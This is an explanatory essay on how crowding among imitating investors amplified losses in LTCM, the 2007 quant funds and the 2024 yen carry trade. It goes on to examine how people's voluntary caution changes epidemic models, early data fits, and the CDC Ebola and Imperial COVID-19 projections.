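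LTCM's success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of major investment banks. Danielsson and Shin describe how the imitators' buying narrowed the price gaps and cut everyone's profits. Calm markets encouraged the traders to borrow more, which narrowed the gaps further and made the trades more dangerous as they became less profitable.

On July 6, 1998, the bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk, and as similar trades were unwound, prices moved against everyone else who held them. Russia defaulted on some of its debt on August 17, and investors rushed to the safest bonds, the kind that LTCM had sold short. The fund lost $550 million on August 21 alone, according to Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). News of its rescue by a group of financial firms came on September 24.

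Danielsson and Shin say that so much imitation and borrowing made a collapse a matter of time, though this is easier to say afterward. Their account explains why a modest shock could do so much damage, but not how much crowding makes a collapse likely.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses. These funds balanced the shares they bought against others they sold short, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. Some of the most consistently profitable funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the usual bell curve, even one such day would be practically impossible, so the risk models were probably wrong.

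Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, it bought the previous day's losing shares and sold the winners short. This strategy profits when prices bounce back and loses when someone keeps selling the same shares for days.

The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. With leverage of 8 to 1, which the researchers thought more realistic, a fund that started with $100 on Monday evening would have had about $75 by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, it would have gained 23.67% on Friday and ended the week with about $93, but if it had cut them in half on Thursday evening, it would have ended with about $84.

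Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund had sold a similar portfolio in a hurry, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Several clues pointed this way:

- Major stock indexes rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so neither a general fall in the market nor the sale of ordinary share funds was a likely cause.
- The losses were largest among middle-sized companies, which such funds tended to prefer because the biggest offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk.
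- Prices rebounded sharply on Friday. If the selling had reflected bad news about the companies, prices would probably have stayed down.

They thought Thursday's losses came mainly from other funds reducing their risk after the first two days. Each fund's decision was prudent by itself, but together the decisions made the losses worse.

The case also links shrinking profits to losses that spread between funds. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into similar funds. A fund using 2-to-1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 9-to-1 leverage in 2007 to earn the same return. The strategy had shown little sign of trouble during the LTCM crisis, perhaps because fewer funds were using it then and they had borrowed less.

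Khandani and Lo stressed that their explanation was tentative. Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, supports it with records of individual trades. They identified two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and the other from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. They also found that traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell suddenly pulled back starting on August 8. The evidence is still indirect, but it fits a rushed sale much better than a run of extraordinarily bad luck.

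### The yen carry trade in August 2024

In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and invests in one with higher rates. Suppose someone borrows ¥150 million at no interest, exchanges it for $1 million at 150 yen to the dollar, and earns 5%, or $50,000, in a year. If the yen strengthens to 140 per dollar, repaying the loan costs about $1,071,000, and the investor loses about $21,000 overall.

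*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes what happened when many people had made this trade. The yen had been rising since July, and Japan's central bank had just raised interest rates. On Friday, August 2, the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 1.8% after slightly disappointing US employment figures. On Monday, the Japanese TOPIX index fell 12%. The VIX, which reflects how much investors expect US share prices to move, briefly rose above 60, far more than its past relationship with share prices would have suggested.

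Lenders and exchanges often require more collateral when prices become volatile, which can force borrowers to sell. Japan's clearing house raised its required deposits by 60–80% for bets that share indexes would rise. The cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum fell by up to 20%, possibly because investors were selling whatever they could to raise cash.

This time the loop stopped within a week. By the close on Friday, August 9, the S&P 500 had regained all it had lost since Monday, and the TOPIX had regained most of its losses. The authorities did not have to intervene, and currencies moved no more than in earlier unwindings. In October 1998, when traders abandoned the same kind of trade, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

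More recently, funds have crowded into AI companies. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), which draws on Goldman Sachs data, reports that hedge funds were net sellers of a group of about 100 AI-related shares for five straight trading days in October 2026. On three days in 2026, funds that study companies, funds that use computer models and funds that combine several strategies all lost more than 0.8%. This had not happened between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the end of 2025. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports that hedge funds then lost over 3% in the week ending November 20. These figures are consistent with crowding, but bad news about AI companies could produce similar losses.

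### Measuring crowding

Nobody has complete data on investors' holdings and borrowing, so researchers estimate crowding from indirect evidence. Khandani and Lo used the total money in similar funds, the leverage needed to maintain returns, and how closely the returns of different types of hedge fund moved together. They also checked whether a fund's return in one month helped predict its return in the next, which can indicate that its assets are hard to sell. Brokers such as Goldman Sachs can see their own clients' trades, but not the rest of the market.

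Estimates from such traces can differ widely. For the yen carry trade, Aquilina and colleagues found about $14 billion in speculative bets on public futures markets, up to about $160 billion in hedge funds' private currency contracts, and about $250 billion in yen loans to non-bank borrowers outside Japan. They chose $250 billion as a rough overall figure and thought it was more likely too low than too high. The futures bets equal about 6% of that figure.

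There is little evidence that these measures can predict losses. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the center of the August turmoil, but BIS published this the following month. Khandani and Lo likewise calculated their measures after the losses, and noted that no academic had produced a timely forecast of when or how such a shock would occur. A fair test would also have to count the times when crowding was high and no losses followed. The carry trade grew for years before August 2024, so anyone who sold at the first sign of crowding would have given up a lot of profit.

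Crowding measures are probably more useful for judging how bad a sell-off could get than for predicting when it will start. In the example with identical funds, someone who knew there were 40 funds instead of 10 could estimate how much damage a 2% shock could do, but not when one would arrive.

Publishing a good measure of crowding could also change how crowded trades are. Khandani and Lo expected the next forced sale to do less damage, because investors now knew how many others held the same positions. If investors respond by reducing their borrowing, the warning could prevent the sell-off it warned of, but if they all try to sell at once, it could start one.

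## How caution changes the course of an epidemic model

The standard epidemic model leaves out the precautions people take in response to an epidemic, such as staying home or wearing masks. These precautions slow the spread, and adding them to the model can turn one tall peak into a long plateau or a series of waves.

### The model without caution

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model in 1927. It contains the infection formula αSI, with susceptible people (S) and infected people (I) now measured as shares of the population. R is the share that has recovered or died. These shares change over time according to

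dS/dt = −αSI,

dI/dt = αSI − γI,

dR/dt = γI,

where α is the contact rate and γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious. If people are infectious for six days on average, γ is 1/6 per day.

The basic reproduction number, R₀ = α/γ, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Suppose it is 2.5. As the epidemic spreads, S falls, and each infected person infects only R₀ × S others on average. I peaks when this number reaches 1, which happens when S is 1/2.5, or 40%. The population then has herd immunity, meaning that infections will decline even if nobody takes precautions.

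Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R₀S). If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, it follows that I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R₀. With S at 40%, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak. The epidemic ends when I returns to zero, which gives the final-size relation:

ln(S) = −R₀(1 − S).

For R₀ = 2.5 the solution is S = 0.107, so about 89% of people eventually catch the disease. Only 60% have caught it by the peak, but so many are infectious then that another 29% catch it before the epidemic ends. In a city of 10 million where 1% of infections are fatal, about 3,900 people a day would die around the peak, and about 89,000 in total.

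### A plateau instead of a peak

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, made the contact rate endogenous by letting it fall as daily deaths, d, rise. In the simplest version of their model, people's caution divides α by 1 + d/d_c, where d_c is the number of daily deaths at which transmission halves. Infections then stop growing when

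R₀ × S / (1 + d/d_c) = 1.

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, S is close to 1, so d = (R₀ − 1) × d_c, or 1.5 times d_c. If d_c is 50 in the example city, deaths level off at about 75 a day instead of climbing to 3,900. When deaths are above 75 a day, people are careful enough to make infections fall, and when deaths are below 75, people relax enough to let infections rise.

The plateau slopes gently downward. At 75 deaths a day, 7,500 people a day catch the disease, which is less than 0.1% of the city. As these people become immune, the others need less caution to keep infections level, so daily deaths fall slowly, following d = d_c × (R₀S − 1). With these numbers, daily deaths take about 18 months to halve. Roughly 22% of the city has caught the disease after a year.

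This kind of caution reduces total infections less than it reduces the peak. People relax as deaths fall, so the epidemic cannot die out until S is down to 40%, the level at which infections decline even without caution. Unless a vaccine arrives first, at least 60% of the city eventually catches the disease, compared with 89% if nobody reacts. Caution can work better if people respond to the total number of deaths so far, which never falls. In simulations by Weitz and colleagues, this response made deaths decline rapidly after the peak.

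The formula for caution is a guess about how people behave. Economists instead often derive behavior from what people want and expect. In the Cleveland Fed's *Modeling Behavioral Responses to COVID-19*, people like being active but fear dying, and each plans ahead using a forecast of the epidemic. The forecast has to match the epidemic that everyone's plans produce. With R₀ at 3.1, the model produces fewer than half as many deaths as the plain SIR model. Individuals ignore most of the risk they create for others, so a government that could dictate everyone's activity would save still more lives, mainly by keeping activity low for longer.

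### Repeated waves

A damping response can overshoot if it comes late. In the example city, infections at first double about every three days. If deaths lag infections by two weeks, today's deaths reflect an epidemic about 3% of its current size, so people are far too relaxed and infections rise well past the plateau. Deaths keep rising for two weeks after infections start to fall, so people stay cautious longer than they need to and infections drop below the plateau. Once deaths have fallen too, people relax and a second wave begins. Weitz and colleagues modeled average hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death and found that longer stays produced larger waves.

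Waves can also arise because people copy one another. *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory Analysis of an Epidemic Model* (2020) describes a simulation in which people adopt the behavior of others who seem better off. Caution becomes the better choice once more than 10% of the population is infected, but normal behavior persists, and infections reach about 18% before most people become careful. Infections then fall to about 5% before people relax, and rise to about 13% in a second wave. The epidemic dies out after two more changes of behavior.

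Whether infections come in waves may depend on how burdensome caution is. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) model caution as a choice whose payoff depends on how common the disease is and how many other people are careful. If being the only careful person is not worthwhile even when the disease is widespread, infections rise to one large peak. If it is worthwhile when the disease is widespread, the model produces repeated waves with lower peaks.

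Fatigue is another possible cause. If people tire of caution while most of them are still susceptible, infections can rise again even though the disease hasn't changed. Weitz and colleagues looked for signs of this in Google's phone location data from 17 US states in the spring of 2020. Their simple model implied that people would move around least when deaths were highest. But in most of the states, movement began to increase before deaths peaked.

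The model could reproduce this pattern if people returned to normal activity as total deaths mounted. If people made no other changes, deaths in the model climbed to levels similar to those without any caution. But if people also adopted lasting habits that made each contact safer, such as wearing masks, the model gave a single peak soon after the low point in movement, as in nearly all the states. This makes fatigue a plausible explanation but doesn't establish it. People might instead have been watching case counts, which turn down before deaths do, or responding to the end of lockdowns.

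### What early data can show

Comparing a model with the first few weeks of data may not reveal that it leaves out caution. *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz, 2019) compared a plain SIR model with one in which people reduce their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. The two epidemics began at nearly the same speed, but far fewer people caught the disease in the one with caution.

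In the example city, on a day with one death, caution lowers transmission by 2% if d_c is 50 and by 1% if d_c is 100. Infections grow at about 24.2% a day in the first case and 24.6% in the second, a difference that ordinary noise in the data would hide. Yet deaths will level off at about 75 a day in the first case and 150 in the second. So even a modeler who knows that people will become cautious can't tell from early data how cautious they will be.

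Frequent updating does not necessarily correct a model that leaves out behavior change. Eksin and colleagues updated both models with a Kalman filter, a method that corrects a forecast each time new data arrive. When the simulated outbreak included behavior change, the plain model kept forecasting poorly, while the model with caution recovered from its early errors. Lucas's forecasters, by contrast, could predict the next quarter well by re-estimating their equations. The difference may be that an epidemic can change course within weeks.

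According to *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (2016), the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 grew more slowly than exponentially in some parts of West Africa even before control measures began. People's own precautions could explain this, but so could transmission mostly within households and villages, where the disease soon runs out of new people to infect.

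### R₀ too low and total infections too high

Fitting the models to a whole wave produces different errors. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths from March to July 2020 in 19 US states and the District of Columbia. One model had a constant contact rate, and in the other three the rate fell as deaths rose. In every location, the constant-rate model gave a lower R₀ but more total infections than the other three.

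The constant model's R₀ was typically 1.26 lower than that of one of the three cautious models, with differences ranging from 0.15 to 2.67. Its estimate of the share of people eventually infected was typically about 3 percentage points higher, and almost 8 points higher in Wisconsin. A preprint of an earlier version of the study (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 locations and also found that the constant model underestimated R₀ and overestimated the share infected.

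Fitting a model with a constant contact rate gives too low an R₀ because the real rate starts high and falls, and the fitted constant lies somewhere in between. The estimate of total infections is too high because deaths in that model can decline only as susceptible people run out. Matching the decline therefore requires a lot of infections, even if caution caused much of it.

To check whether flaws in the data had caused the two errors, Pant and colleagues simulated deaths from a model with a known amount of caution. The constant model made the same errors, and they grew as the simulated people became more cautious.

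They also proved part of the result. Let A be the share of people ever infected, so that S ends at 1 − A. In the SIR model, each day's fall in ln(S) equals the contact rate times I. Everyone who catches the disease eventually stops being infectious, so γI adds up to A over the whole epidemic. If caution never raises the contact rate above its starting value, ln(S) cannot fall by more than R₀A in total. Therefore

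ln(1 − A) + R₀A ≥ 0,

and the two sides are equal if nobody is cautious. For R₀ = 2.5, the left side is 0.55 when A is 70%, zero when A is about 89%, and −0.62 when A is 95%. Since it is negative for every A above 89%, a cautious population cannot end up with more infections than a careless one.

The proof compares epidemics with the same R₀, but the fitted models have different ones. A modeler who ignores caution might estimate R₀ at 2, which implies that 80% of people will be infected, when the true value is 3.5. If people relax as deaths fall, the true total could be anywhere from about 71% to 97%, so the modeler's 80% could be too high or too low. Pant and colleagues call the pair of errors mathematically inevitable, but their proof does not establish that.

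For a smaller outbreak of 316 cases, a model without behavior change predicted far too few infections. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) reports that this model estimated a reproduction number just below 1 throughout, and its simulated epidemics died out after infecting one or two people. The best model with behavior change predicted 235 cases on average. A shortage of susceptible people probably can't explain why such a small outbreak ended, so the model without behavior change could fit the outbreak only if the disease barely spread. Pant and colleagues had ruled out an R₀ below 1.2 in advance, and even at 1.2 the final-size relation gives 31% infected.

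Other studies have found similar underestimates of R₀. In simulations of a sexually transmitted infection, *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015) found that a model without behavior change estimated R₀ at 1.03 when the true value was 1.2. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* used time spent watching television as a proxy for how much people stayed home during the 2009 flu epidemic. The standard model's estimate of transmission was about 13% lower than the estimate from the model with television data.

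But adding behavior does not guarantee a reliable estimate of R₀. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, fitted three models that included behavior to the first wave in nine places. The estimates for London ranged only from 2.38 to 2.77. For Santiago, Chile, the model that took behavior from mobility data gave 4.20, while the two that made it endogenous gave 1.87 and 1.77. That gap is about twice the typical difference that Pant and colleagues found between models with and without caution.

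The results from the 20 locations also depend on which places the study included. It left out places where average deaths in the last two weeks were above 40% of the peak, because a wave without a clear decline is hard to fit. But strong caution can produce this kind of plateau, so the study may have excluded some of the places where behavior mattered most.

The models with caution fitted the deaths better in at least 18 of the 20 locations. This evidence is weakened by the extra parameter each of them could adjust, although the researchers also used a statistical comparison that partly allows for this. In New York, deaths rose and fell fairly symmetrically and the constant model fitted them better, even though New Yorkers had changed their behavior a great deal. A good fit from a model without caution is therefore poor evidence that people did not react.

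### Behavioral models before COVID-19

Epidemiologists could model the effect of caution long before 2020. *A generalization of the Kermack-McKendrick deterministic epidemic model* (Capasso and Serio, 1978) replaced the infection term αSI with one that need not rise in proportion to the number of infected people. The risk of infection can then level off when many people are ill, as it would if people became more careful. Some later models of HIV let transmission decline as the virus became more common.

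In 1993 the economist Tomas Philipson and the judge Richard Posner published a book about AIDS, *Private Choices and Public Health*. Eskridge and Weimer (1994), in *The Economics Epidemic in an AIDS Perspective*, describe its model, in which a person has risky sex only if the expected benefit is positive:

B − C × (1 − P₁) × P₂ > 0.

Here B is the benefit, C is the cost of becoming infected, P₁ is the chance that the person already has the virus, and P₂ is the chance that the partner has it. If P₂ rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises tenfold, and some people will decide the risk is no longer worth taking. Philipson and Posner said that accounting for this response corrected a tendency of medical models to predict too much spread.

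Eskridge and Weimer replied that this insight was already largely in the medical literature. They also thought the model made people too rational, since many who caught HIV did not know the risk, had partners who lied to them, or were acting under pressure. These objections are strongest against the book's conclusion that government intervention should be presumed unwarranted. They are weaker against the claim that people respond to danger, because people can do so on average even if many misjudge it.

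*Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic* (Auld, 2006) measured how gay men in San Francisco changed their behavior as HIV spread in the 1980s. When the share of people with HIV rose by 10%, the average man reduced his risky behavior by about 5%. If his risk of infection was proportional to both that share and his risky behavior, it would have risen by about 4.5% instead of 10%. The men who took the most risks cut back less than the others, so the response may have slowed the epidemic less than if every man had cut back by the average amount.

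Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, argued that if people protect themselves more as a disease spreads, they also protect themselves less as it disappears. A successful vaccination campaign can thus make its own last stage harder, because people see less reason to get vaccinated once the disease is rare.

These ideas did not reach everyone who might have used them. In 2011, 33 years after Capasso and Serio's paper, *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* stated that nobody had yet tackled the important question of how to model people's responses to the state and history of an epidemic. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies that modeled measures against COVID-19. Only 38% of those studies tried to include human behavior, often through a single factor such as compliance or mobility.

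Gozzi and colleagues say that modelers largely neglected endogenous behavior during the pandemic. Most models that included it were older and often untested against real outbreaks, and mobility data let researchers represent changes in behavior without explaining them.

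## Epidemic projections compared with what people did

Two of the best-known epidemic projections of recent decades explicitly assumed that people would not change their behavior. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 2015. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Neither epidemic reached the projected totals, but that alone does not show that the models were wrong, because the projections depended on behavior staying the same.

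### The CDC's Ebola estimate

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) produced the CDC's figures in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, using a spreadsheet model that followed patients from infection to recovery or burial. In late August, reported cases in the two countries combined were doubling about every 20 days. If this continued "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", such as safer burials, the model projected about 8,000 cases by September 30 and 550,000 by January 20.

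The higher figure of 1.4 million allows for unreported cases. The CDC team compared experts' figure for the number of hospital beds in use on one day with the number the model implied. The experts' figure was about 2.5 times as large, so the team multiplied the cases by 2.5.

A 16-week projection depends heavily on the growth rate. If 8,000 cases on September 30 double every 20 days, they reach about 390,000 by January 20, compared with about 56,000 if they double every 40 days. The published total is higher than 390,000 because cases in Liberia were growing faster than the average. Over the first two weeks, the model's projections were close, about 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone.

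The same paper also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January 20 if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December. Each 30-day delay in starting to expand treatment units would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. Meltzer and colleagues warned that people might spontaneously change how they cared for the sick or buried the dead, and suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, although their own projection covered almost five months.

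The World Health Organization counted about 28,600 cases in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea over the whole epidemic, around 5% of the 550,000 projected for the first two countries by January. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the agency's much lower new estimates to more hospital treatment, effective isolation at home, safe burials and "significant behavioral change". The agency also cut the multiplier for unreported cases to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, so the projection of 1.4 million may have been too high for a reason unrelated to behavior.

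People's own caution is hard to separate from the official response. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that cases rose steeply in several districts until November, then declined in many areas in December as new treatment beds opened. A safe burial also needs a trained team and a family willing to call one.

Modelers at the time could have allowed for such changes. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, from October 2014, let the rates of hospitalization and safe burial vary over time and named the CDC model as one that did not.

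### Imperial College's Report 9

The Imperial projection comes from *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. It simulated individuals who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Each infected person in the simulation at first infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of infections were fatal.

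The famous death tolls are projections for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", in which case 81% of people would catch the disease. According to the introduction, significant spontaneous changes in behaviour are "highly likely" even without government orders.

Report 9 included some behavioral responses by the public, but only to government measures. It assumed that only half of households would comply with a request to quarantine, that people told to keep their distance would spend more time with their families, and that closing schools would raise contacts in the community by 25%. In some scenarios, the government ordered distancing when weekly intensive care cases passed a threshold and lifted the order when they fell.

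| Scenario for Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation, household quarantine and distancing by people over 70, for about three months | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: four measures, including distancing by everyone, with some switched on and off over two years | 8,700–39,000 |

The United Kingdom went into lockdown on March 23. By May 4 it had recorded 28,374 deaths, according to the regional newspaper Costa News. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports the Imperial team's estimate that 3.2% to 4.0% of people in 11 European countries had caught the virus by that date.

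The United Kingdom recorded more than 150,000 deaths in the first two years of the pandemic, well below Report 9's mitigation figure but above even its worst suppression scenario, which gave 120,000. During those years, restrictions were imposed and lifted, and vaccines and more infectious variants arrived. The United States passed one million deaths in May 2022, a little under half of the 2.2 million projected for an unmitigated epidemic. Report 9's unmitigated figures were therefore much higher than the actual tolls, but it overestimated what suppression would achieve in Britain.

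### Whether "broken" is fair

Both projections were conditional, and neither condition held, so the outcomes don't show that the projections were false. The parts that could be checked soon after publication held up fairly well. The CDC's model was close for two weeks. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an epidemiologist put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days, within the range explored in Report 9.

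A better complaint is that projections assuming no voluntary response are a poor baseline for judging a policy. Suppose 500,000 people would die if nobody reacted, 200,000 if people took precautions voluntarily, and 40,000 if the government also ordered a lockdown. The lockdown then saves 160,000 lives, but anyone who uses 500,000 as the baseline will credit it with saving 460,000.

The Imperial team's later estimate of lives saved by official measures includes all the deaths that people's own precautions would have prevented anyway. According to Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, the researchers subtracted the observed deaths in 11 countries from the number their model predicted without interventions. The difference was about 3.1 million deaths by early May, including 470,000 in the United Kingdom.

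The omission may matter even more for the mitigation scenario in Report 9. Ferguson and colleagues found that demand for intensive care would exceed capacity at least eightfold, and concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. But the scenario assumed that people would do nothing beyond the listed measures, even as hospitals filled up. Voluntary caution would probably have lowered the peak, though it would have had to cut demand to an eighth or less to keep it within capacity. Report 9 also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, which by itself would make its projected death toll too low.

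### How governments and the press read the numbers

The CDC wanted its Ebola projection to be self-defeating. The agency's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and explained what had to happen to keep them from coming true.

News reports could easily leave out the condition. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, called the figure a worst-case scenario, although the model had extended the current trend and adjusted for unreported cases. The figure was also out of date when it appeared, because it was based on data from August and left out the US relief effort then under way (Infection Control Today, *CDC Develops New Modeling Tool*, 2014).

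The Healthcare Purchasing News headline *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population* presented Report 9's unmitigated scenario as an unconditional prediction, even though the article quoted the words "in an unmitigated epidemic". Report 9's wording made this reading somewhat easier, because it often uses "we predict" to describe what would happen under an assumption.

The UK government's *Chapter 5*, part of an official review of the pandemic, says that people often mistook scenarios for predictions, and that early requests to modelers focused on "predicting the future". Policymakers often took comfort in a line on a graph. The review also says that future policies and people's behavior heavily influence each other, and that calibrating behavior in a model can be extremely difficult.

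On March 25, 2020, SPI-M-O (2020), the modeling group that advised the UK government, explained that it could not predict how policies would change, so its labels "Reasonable Worst Case" and "Optimistic Scenario" referred only to deaths in the first wave. The group also expected that the fewer people caught the virus in that wave, the larger the later waves would be once restrictions ended. A minister who remembered the label "optimistic" but not its definition could therefore have missed the risk of larger later waves.

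Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the UK inquiry of treating speculation as fact when it found that an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives. The figure came from modeling by Ferguson's team. Any such estimate depends heavily on how much people had already reduced their contacts in the week before the lockdown.

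### How much people changed without orders

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) estimated how much of the fall in US consumer activity came from legal orders, using phone location records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses between March 1 and May 16, 2020.

A simple comparison of places with and without stay-at-home orders is misleading, because a bad outbreak both frightens customers and prompts officials to act. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses that faced different rules within the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while the neighboring Iowa towns of Davenport and Bettendorf did not.

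Overall, visits fell by about 60%. The simple comparison implies that an order by itself cut visits by about half, but the comparison within commuting zones puts the effect at about 7%. Goolsbee and Syverson describe this as 7 of the 60 percentage points. The 7% is strictly a gap between similar businesses that had both lost most of their customers, but on either reading the orders account for roughly a tenth of the decline.

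The estimate is fairly consistent, at about 7% along borders with places that never had an order and 8% where one side acted earlier. When governments repealed their orders, visits rose by about 5%. In a later update in *Drivers of Economic Decline*, Goolsbee and Syverson found an effect of about 8% when states lifted orders in the summer of 2020 and 9% when some states reimposed them in the fall, although they had less detailed data on local policies for those periods.

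Fear of infection probably explains most of the rest. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. They also fell by over 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry, compared with about 45% at the least busy fifth.

Orders had a large effect on where people went. Restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocery and other food stores by about 27%.

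The border comparison removes anything that affected both sides equally, which helps isolate an order's effect but can also hide part of it. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa, or kept Moline's residents out of Davenport's shops, visits would fall on both sides and the estimate would be too low. Goolsbee and Syverson considered whether people crossed the border to escape an order, which would make the estimate too high, but they found no sign of customers traveling farther. They call their estimate an upper bound, which seems too strong because it accounts for only the second kind of spillover.

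Store visits are also an imperfect guide to infections. The data leave out factories, schools and private homes, and a masked customer who spends two minutes in a shop counts the same as an unmasked one who stays for an hour.

Other researchers found larger effects of policy on other outcomes. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a study by Sumedha Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, but they object that it could not rule out that employment had started falling before the policies began. They also object that a study by Olivier Coibion and colleagues, which found that lockdowns greatly reduced spending, relied on people's own reports of whether they were under lockdown. They cite evidence from South Korea, where employment collapsed in regions with large outbreaks even though the government imposed no large lockdowns.

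The split between policy and voluntary behavior is therefore uncertain and probably differs between shopping, work and infections. But even if policy accounted for 60% of the change, the voluntary response would still be substantial. Report 9 predicted this kind of response but did not model it.

### Whether modeling behavior improves forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score than the CDC and Imperial scenarios because forecasters are supposed to anticipate how people will react. A preprint of *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared regularly updated models of deaths around the world. When forecasting 12 weeks ahead, the best model had a typical error of 23.7%, compared with 98.8% for the one Imperial maintained. The published version notes that Imperial's model and many others based on transmission tended to overestimate deaths. It suggests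 that people and governments responded to worsening conditions, so growth rarely stayed exponential.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested this explanation more directly. They began with about 490,000 forecasts of US deaths, produced by 61 models and submitted to a collection run with the CDC. Over various periods, many of the models were less accurate than the simple assumption that deaths would stay at their latest level.

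That crude forecast may have done well because caution tends to hold deaths near a plateau. The forecast captures this, one of caution's main effects, without modeling caution itself.

Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model, SEIRb, in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death. In the model, people can react to rising and falling risk at different speeds. For each week from May 2020 to March 2021, they fitted the model to the data available by then and forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 states and territories.

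SEIRb did better than the median forecast of all the models, which is usually hard to beat. It ranked in the top 10 for short-term forecasts and second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the behavioral response, it did worse than the median and most of the individual models. Adjusting the model to the latest data just before each forecast also helped, but only for about the first eight weeks.

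This is good evidence that ignoring changes in behavior makes forecasts worse, but weaker evidence that modelers have to make the response endogenous, because some successful teams used data on mobility and government policies instead. One of the best long-term models did include a feedback, but from governments, which it assumed would impose restrictions when projected deaths passed 8 per million people per day. SEIRb combines people's caution with official restrictions, so its success does not show which mattered more.

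Its creators also had hindsight, because they built SEIRb after the period it forecast and knew that the epidemic had come in waves. They restricted the data used for each forecast, but acknowledged that later knowledge probably influenced the design. The 53 locations also provide much less independent evidence than 53 unrelated outbreaks would, because outbreaks in different states were related.

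Gozzi and colleagues also tested how well their three behavioral models fitted and forecast deaths. In addition to the mobility model, they tested a group model, which moved people into a more cautious group as deaths rose, and a formula model, which directly reduced the infection rate as recent and total deaths rose. The table shows in how many of the nine places each model performed best, and the last row gives the median forecast score.

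| Task and measure | Group model | Mobility model | Formula model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting past deaths: average error | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Fitting past deaths: weighted interval score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fitting past deaths: score with a penalty for extra parameters | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Forecasting four weeks ahead: weighted interval score | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Median forecast score relative to a no-change forecast, all places together | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

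The weighted interval score is higher when a forecaster's ranges are wider or when outcomes fall outside them, so lower is better. A relative score of 0.64 means the group model scored 36% lower than a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level.

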